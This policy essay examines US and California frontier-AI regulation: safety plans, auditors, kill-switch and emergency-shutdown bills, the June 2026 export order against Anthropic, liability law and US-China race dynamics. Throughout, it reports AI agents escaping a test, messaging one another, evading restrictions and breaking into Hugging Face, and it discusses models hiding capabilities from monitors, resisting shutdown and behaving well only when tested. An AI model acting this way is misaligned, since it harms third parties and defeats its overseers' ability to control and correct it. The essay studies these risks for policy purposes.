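In an early dispute over California's law, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the plan was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the under secretary set minimum requirements for plans within 180 days, so a company could no longer choose to write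 a plan without specifics.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own auditors. The bill bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on an audit's results. But auditors would still want to be hired again, which could make them lenient. There are perhaps five very large developers, so an auditor that lost one as a client could lose a fifth of its income. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid the agencies to rate them.

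The main protection against lenient assessors is the risk of losing their licence. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This should discourage lenient approvals, but it also gives an IVO a reason to list every possible weakness, which could make the important ones harder to spot. Lawsuits would add very little pressure, because injured people could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

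Government inspectors would not depend on clients. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses a different federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five frontier labs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, would start with government assessors and gradually hand the work to private ones if a healthy market developed. That order makes sense, since licensing private assessors is of little use until there are competent applicants. But a government team would need expensive staff and computers, and it could also make mistakes. According to LawAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures in the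 summer of 2026.

### Internal use and evidence of compliance

Regulators find it hardest to see what companies do with models they have not released. Under SB 53, large developers normally send the state a summary every three months of "any assessment" they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

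Employees are another source of information. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections cover only employees whose jobs include managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without such duties who noticed agents leaving messages for one another would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

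The FRONTIER Act would go further, because IVOs could examine internal models and interview the staff who run them. But a report every six months could come too late. About ten weeks passed between the first agent's message in May and the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. An assessor working inside the company would have had a much better chance of noticing, and Newsom's order asked officials to consider requiring such assessors.

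There is little public evidence yet on how well companies comply. California's first annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due in January 2027, but they will leave out companies' names. Outsiders will be able to count the reports but will not know how many incidents went unreported.

### Proposals to strengthen or loosen the rules

California may soon replace much of its current regulatory model. In November 2026, Governor Newsom announced recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set minimum safety standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and companies would have to report more kinds of incident. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which lets the state certify IVOs, and officials must publish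 the application rules by May 2027.

Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide much of this. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Becerra has promised "independent verification" and "full incident reporting". Newsom planned an order in December to let agencies start preparing before the bills pass.

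Under SB 53, a company could describe an event like the Hugging Face break-in in one short paragraph, and the Office of Emergency Services has no authority to demand a technical inquiry. LawAI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, and requiring developers to keep evidence for five years. It would also extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so that a company could not avoid a report because the model involved was trained with just under 10^26 operations.

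In Congress in November, Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would add corrective orders and near-miss reports. Corrective orders could stop a company from ignoring an IVO's advice. Near-miss reports would be most useful for events like the June 27 alert. Airlines have reported near misses for decades, partly because American regulators generally don't punish pilots who report their own honest mistakes. AI engineers would probably need similar assurances before they reported theirs.

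Anthropic has circulated a looser alternative. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill in October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That change would still leave evaluators unlicensed, so a regulator could not strike off one that approved every client, and developers could hire the most lenient one they found.

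## Government orders to shut a model down

If safety plans and audits fail, a government may want to shut a model down against its developer's wishes. Congress has not yet passed a law written for that purpose. Two House bills from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would create such a power. The Trump administration had already forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, apparently by using export law.

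### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. It would require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write detailed rules within 90 days. When writing them, it would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

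A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn them off. Shutting a model off for only some users is harder, as Anthropic found in June when it could not separate foreign users from American ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supports the bill because, he says, no current law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

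The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
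- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, meaning that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is very broad. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition doesn't require any risk. A shopping agent that ignored its owner's budget to collect discount codes would arguably qualify. The order has to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out shutting down a model in such a case, but the secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

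The bill is also too narrow because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test involving a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

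The bill applies only to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, and only to companies that sold access and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means one particular model, a company could release a new model in July and face no duties for it until at least the following January. The secretary could fix this by rule, but only Congress could change the exclusion for testing.

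### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary would first have to find that a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) was "imminent", meaning present or impending. The secretary could therefore act before a model was released or had caused any harm. But the threshold is so high that the secretary might not have been able to use this power against the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

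The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If the secretary served an order on March 1, the company would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it waited until then, the secretary would have until April 10 to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would expire by April 15, after 45 days. The secretary would have to share the information behind the order and would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.

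To keep the model off longer, the secretary would need to issue a final order before then and set out the facts and reasons in a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, so the model could stay off until mid-July. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The company could apply at any point to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

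| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| First appeal | To the same secretary within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days | Hearing before the secretary or a chosen officer |
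| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order |
| Maximum civil penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

Under both bills, the order would stay in force while the company appealed. The fines are much larger than those for failing to report an incident, but a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If most of that came from one model, paying even $20 million a day in fines could cost less than switching it off. The FRONTIER Act has a stronger deterrent for executives, because anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. A court would also have to issue an injunction once the government showed that someone had violated the order or was about to.

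### From first harm to a complete stop

The July break-in gives a rough idea of how long an order would take. The table starts on July 11, when agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It assumes that each bill applied and that OpenAI reported on the last permitted day. Neither bill sets a deadline for the secretary to act. The table allows three days, because in June the government's order reached Anthropic three days after the company released its models.

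| Stage | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI links the attack to its agents | Day 9 | Day 9 |
| OpenAI reports the incident | Day 24 (15-day limit) | Day 12 (72-hour limit) |
| The secretary makes a finding and issues an order | Day 27 | Day 15 |
| OpenAI switches the model off | Day 27 | Day 15 |

Most of the delay in shutting a model down comes from reporting under the Kill Switch Act and from detection under the FRONTIER Act. Switching the model off takes only hours if it runs on the company's own servers. Congress could cut the total delay under the Kill Switch Act from 27 days to 15 by giving both bills the same reporting deadline.

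Even 15 days would have been too slow. The break-in took about three days, and OpenAI began stopping its tests on July 19, before any report would have been due. A company that knows its agents are attacking someone will usually stop them without an order. An order is more useful when the company disagrees that there is a danger, or wants to restart too soon.

A government order might have helped most after the June 27 alert, when OpenAI let its evaluation continue. But neither bill clearly allows an order at that point. The agents were still in a structured test, and an official would have struggled to show an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, has pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment rules would apply before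 an agent escaped, so they would not depend on anyone noticing the escape.

When harm can happen within minutes, a shutdown switch is useful only if the company's own staff or software can use it without first asking the federal government. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is closer to what is needed. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to build the switch, but it would not specify when to use it unless the department's rules went further.

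### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two models share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a request from senior officials to withdraw the models.

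At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter that requires an export licence immediately, with no public comment period. It had often used such letters to restrict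 sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Export law does not fit chatbots well. When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and only the answer goes to the customer. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January, the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That is a better reason for blocking those answers than for blocking all use by foreigners, including harmless requests such as help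 with a spreadsheet.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government had given the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little to check the result against.

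Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the order. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government. Some people who favour strong oversight also objected. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI regulation, called export control the "least answerable" instrument the administration had.

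Officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The Commerce Department eventually accepted less, letting about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifting all controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government more access to its models before release. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

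The June order shows that the government can take a commercial model offline in an evening if the company complies. But export law controls who can use a model rather than what it does. If Anthropic could have identified its American users, it could have continued serving them. If the government had issued a similar order to OpenAI in July, the company's American staff could have kept running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The June dispute was also about people misusing a model, so it provides little evidence of how well the government could stop a system acting on its own.

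Officials may not need a formal order to restrict a model. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the White House had vetted, although the company had not planned to.

### Copies and dependent services

Orders under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a banned model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid an order by making small changes and renaming the model. But no order can recall copied weights, and these orders would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. They would not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy in another country.

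The Kill Switch Act might not cover open-weight developers, since it applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. If it did cover them, a strict requirement that they be able to shut their models down would amount to a ban on open weights. When updating the definitions, the secretary would have to consider how companies make their weights available, but the bill does not settle whether publishing them would remain legal.

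Shutting a model down can also cause harm. The June order came with no transition period, and the think tank CEPA argues that it hurt the network defenders Mythos 5 was meant to help. A hospital that used a model to sort urgent scans could face worse consequences. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* adds that very strict controls encourage foreign customers to buy from other countries, even if the products are worse.

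Supporters of shutdown powers can reply that an order need not switch everything off. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for proportionate remedies, which both bills allow. Anthropic's new filter, for example, sends blocked requests to an older model instead of leaving the user with nothing. Partial measures like this suit dangers that officials understand well. If nobody knows why an agent is attacking other computers, a complete shutdown is safer, but hospitals will need a backup they have already tested.

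### Misuse of the power by officials

Many critics thought the June order might be political. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that officials wanted to punish the company, but the suspicion was hard to rebut because the order was secret and had no published standard. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials now have a kill switch for American AI companies whenever someone finds a flaw.

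The best reply is that officials already have much of this power, and a statute could limit it. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. The Kill Switch Act would limit the power only weakly. Most widely used models sometimes pursue a goal nobody intended, so a secretary who wanted to pressure a company could probably find an incident the act covers. The order would also have no end date. Moving the decision to an independent commission might not help much, since the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

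The FRONTIER Act has better protections. Had it been in force in June, it would have required the commerce secretary to identify a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and to send Congress the order and the reasons for it within three days. But no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to decide whether the law itself was constitutional. A secretary could therefore impose a provisional order for 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, and then withdraw it without having to defend the evidence to a judge.

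Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days while the model stays off. The company could then challenge a bad order early without delaying a justified shutdown. Anthropic's draft bill would go further by requiring the government to persuade a court before blocking a model, which is riskier when the danger is urgent.

The FRONTIER Act would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another order like the one in June, because officials could cite some other national-security ground.

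Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends, and he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company could argue that a Homeland Security order was really about catastrophic risk and therefore unenforceable, because the Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8. Judges would then have to decide which secretary had authority, possibly while the model was still running.

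## Liability for harm and legal duties for AI agents

A shutdown order doesn't compensate people a model has already harmed, who usually have to sue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks lawsuits are also the best way to prevent harm. Bessent told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But most liability law deals with harm that follows from somebody's decision, and nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face.

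### Who would pay and what a victim must prove

Suppose an airline licenses a model and uses it as an agent to find cheaper parts, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to read the price list. The supplier could sue the airline, which gave the agent its task and access, or the developer, which trained the model. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that courts have few precedents for dividing the blame. OpenAI couldn't have blamed anyone else in July, because it both built and ran the agents.

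To win a negligence claim, the supplier would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused the harm. A reasonable company guards only against dangers it could foresee, so the first victim of a new kind of behaviour has the weakest case. OpenAI would find it hard to call the July break-in unforeseeable after its staff traced the June 27 alert to agents. But American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the claimant is a stranger to the defendant, and a hacked company's losses are mostly financial.

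In a product liability case, the victim generally has to show that the product was defective, for example because a safer design was feasible, or that it lacked a proper warning. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, but in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a judge let a product claim proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's death. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that some AI systems change after release, which makes their design harder to define. OpenAI never sold the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, so a court might not consider it a product.

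Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. A judge might object that AI use is now common, though only a few companies train frontier models.

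Employers also pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and some scholars would apply the same rule to AI agents. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only if the employee broke a legal duty, and AI agents have no legal duties.

### Hacking laws and the first lawsuits

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody "liable under current law".

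California's law may be easier to use. On September 29, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under the state's computer-crime statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a law in force since January, which stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone to access them. OpenAI can reply that it did not link the attack to its agents until July 20. LASST's best answer is probably that staff had known for weeks that agents were getting around their restrictions, though that would not by itself show that they knew about the Hugging Face breach.

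LASST has sued OpenAI, asking the court to stop the company's agents from hacking again (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California also sued the company in November, and OpenAI replied that the case "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). That objection has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models, but a defendant usually cannot escape liability by showing that others did the same thing.

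### Proposed liability laws

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to apply product liability to AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee says the bill would let private parties, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, so it could cover the July break-in.

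Hawley has since proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would amend the federal hacking law to create civil and criminal liability for developers and operators (葉, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers liable even if they took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state bill that applies strict liability to catastrophic harm.

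| Proposal | Who would pay | What the victim or prosecutor must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | Negligent design, failure to warn, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers | They lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators | They deployed the agent recklessly |
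| CLAIM Act | Developers | The agent caused harm |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Frontier developers | The model caused catastrophic harm |

Senators have also discussed a general duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Senator Blackburn's draft bill contains a similar duty. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes that duty as covering foreseeable harm, so it would be weakest for behaviour nobody expected.

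The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Europeans will instead rely mainly on national negligence law and a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from December 9, 2026. That directive lets courts presume a product is defective if technical complexity makes this excessively hard to prove. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

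### Harm larger than the company

None of these laws can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A $2 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5% and society's expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion, so it is well worth buying.

The company benefits much less, because it can lose no more than $100 billion. Under strict liability, spending $2 billion on the precaution would reduce its expected payment only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. Negligence gives it a slightly better reason to act. If courts required the precaution, a company that took it would owe nothing, so it would save the full $1 billion, but that is still only half of what the precaution costs. This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell identified, and making fault easier to prove does not solve it.

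Strict liability would give a company with more to lose a stronger reason to be careful, and would make this precaution worth buying for a company that could pay at least $400 billion in damages. But a company's market value is a poor measure of what it could pay, because its shares would probably collapse after a disaster of that size.

### Punitive damages for smaller harms

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. When a model causes a smaller harm that reveals such a risk, he would have courts add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, so that the company pays in advance for harm that could not be compensated after a disaster.

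In the example above, the company could not pay $900 billion of the $1 trillion, and a 1% chance of that loss amounts to an expected loss of $9 billion. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller escape that does $50 million in damage. A court could make the company bear the missing $9 billion in expectation by adding $90 billion to the damages whenever the smaller escape occurred. If the $2 billion precaution halved the chance of both events, it would now save the company about $5 billion on average, so the company would buy it.

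An award like that would almost certainly fail in an American court today. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss would rarely be constitutional. That would limit them here to about $450 million, or half a percent of what the formula requires. Weil treats the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current law (*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*).

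The punitive damages would also depend on a probability nobody knows how to measure. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% instead of 1%, the damages would fall from $90 billion to $9 billion.

Companies might also prevent the small harms without making the catastrophe less likely. A filter that blocked only minor escapes could save the company billions while removing the warnings that everyone else relied on. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together, so that punitive damages are large only if reducing the small harm also tends to reduce the large one. This is sensible in principle, but a court would need expert evidence about how one kind of failure relates to another that has never happened. A possible $90 billion bill also gives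 companies a strong reason to hide small escapes.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer could pay victims if the developer ran out of money, and would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards before any harm occurred and charge more if they were poor.

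Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve companies' incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful they are. It tends to weaken those incentives when insurers can't, because a company then pays the same premium however careful it is. Even METR and Redwood examined only one week of agent activity at OpenAI, so an insurer judging a whole year would need far more access. Shavell also warns that financial requirements can keep out companies with few assets even when their activities are worthwhile.

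The amount of cover needed is a more basic obstacle. The company in the example would need $300 billion of insurance on top of its own assets to make the precaution worth buying. American nuclear plants have only about $16 billion of cover per accident from insurance and an industry pool, even though nuclear insurers have decades of operating records to study. If Congress required cover that nobody would sell, it would in effect impose a ban.

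Weil still wants liability to be the centre of AI governance. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil has the better case for harms the size of the Hugging Face break-in, which a large company can easily pay for, but his opponents are more persuasive about catastrophes, at least while courts limit punitive damages so tightly.

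Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes some policymakers' proposals to give companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. Companies might be more open if their disclosures could not be used against them in court, but Congress would be giving up a financial incentive for safety, so the audits would have to be good enough to make up for it.

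### Agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors suggest designing AI agents to follow the law themselves. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they argue that agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, should refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) starts from the law on people who act for others. A driver whose boss orders him to run red lights is still responsible, which gives him a reason to refuse. An AI agent that simply obeys has no such reason, and a criminal could use thousands of them without worrying that one might go to the police.

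O'Keefe and his co-authors would give agents legal duties without giving them rights. These duties could also fix the problem with employer-style liability, because a court could find that an agent had broken one and make the company pay. The Future of Life Institute is wary of letting companies shift blame to their software, and its model product-liability bill would bar AI models from legal personhood. These positions are compatible as long as the company remains responsible for the agent's conduct.

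Human law doesn't always transfer well to AI, however. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Some conduct is also harmless when one person does it but damaging when millions of agents do it, as could happen in financial markets. An agent could therefore obey every current law and still cause serious harm.

Teaching an agent the law does not guarantee that it will comply, so a developer would also have to make it obey reliably. A few agents refused to join the July attack, which shows that current models can recognise an obvious crime, but hundreds of others took part.

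### Agents that may be too dangerous to build

Michael Cohen and four co-authors argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that developers should not build highly capable agents trained to plan over long periods to get as much reward as possible. "Reward" is the score that training teaches the agent to increase. People could lower that score by correcting the agent or turning it off, so a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to stop them.

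Testing may not reveal the danger. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape human control is itself unsafe, but if the test doesn't, a capable agent may recognise it and behave well until it has a better opportunity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told senators in September that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Cohen and his co-authors conclude that governments should keep developers from building such agents, which would require a ban like the one discussed earlier.

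As with the proposed ban on superintelligence, the main difficulty is deciding which systems to cover. Companies already use rewards to train agents for long tasks, and many of those agents are useful and easy to shut down. The argument is much stronger for agents that could prevent people from shutting them down. Customers may not insist on waiting until developers can tell the two kinds of agent apart. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible ways to make them safe, and notes that this has not happened.

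### Systems that no penalty deters

Damages and prison deter people because people care about losing money and freedom, but an AI agent has neither to lose. The threat of being shut down might affect its behaviour, but an agent that tries to avoid shutdown has as much reason to hide as to obey the law. A legal duty can still specify what developers should train an agent to do, but the penalties have to fall on people and companies.

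Collecting damages becomes difficult when the developer is bankrupt or a stranger is running a downloaded model. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would make developers that publish a model's weights liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, the victim could collect the full amount from any of them. This would give victims more chances to find a solvent defendant, but it would not stop an agent that is already running.

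Governments could also require companies to deny resources to escaped agents. For example, cloud providers might have to identify their customers, as banks do, and cut off any agent without a known owner. This would make it harder for an escaped agent to rent computers or pay for services. But it would have done little against the July agents, which broke into other companies' machines instead of renting them.

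## International agreements and the problem of rival countries

Each law covered so far binds only the people and companies that one government can reach. The United States could ban superintelligence and still be harmed if a company elsewhere built it. Opponents of American limits also argue that such limits would give China the lead. This is a good argument against only some laws, and its strength depends largely on how dangerous advanced AI is.

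### The race argument and three replies

If superintelligence would give whoever built it first a lasting military and economic advantage, and China would keep working on it during an American pause, the pause would do little to reduce the risk of losing control. It would mainly change who built the system, possibly to a government with no free press or independent courts to expose its mistakes. The United States would also lose bargaining power, since a country that has fallen behind has little to offer in exchange for a rival slowing down. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous can accept this argument, and may want the more careful country to build it first.

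President Trump told the UN in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot", Roll Call reports. If so, it can adopt some safety rules and stay ahead. If American companies are nine months ahead, for example, a single six-week delay for testing would shorten their lead by less than a sixth.

A country also bears much of the harm from its own accidents. In the July incident, one American company's agents attacked another American company, based in New York, so the United States would benefit from preventing a repeat even without China's agreement. Rules on containing and monitoring agents delay developers much less than a pause would, so the race argument is weaker against them.

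Few companies can train a frontier model, and most of them are American. A US law would therefore cover much of the world's most advanced AI development. Chinese developers also learn from American research and products, so slowing American development might slow them too, though probably by less.

China may prefer mutual restraint to a race. Its leaders have their own reasons to fear an AI system they cannot control, including the threat it could pose to their rule.

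### How beliefs about risk change the game

A simple game with invented numbers shows when mutual restraint is possible. The United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. If there is no catastrophe, each gets 6 points if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each country that races also adds a probability p of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 points. The table gives the average American result for three values of p, and China's results mirror them.

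| | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the US races | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Only China races | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Both race | 2 | −2 | −6 |

At 1%, the United States does better by racing no matter what China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 points instead of 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not solve it. A treaty would need to penalize cheating by more than the one point a cheater gains.

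At 3%, a country no longer gains by racing alone, but racing is still the better choice if the other country races. Both countries will hold back as long as each is confident that the other is doing so, which makes inspections more important than penalties. At 5%, the United States should hold back even if China races, though Americans would still badly want China to stop.

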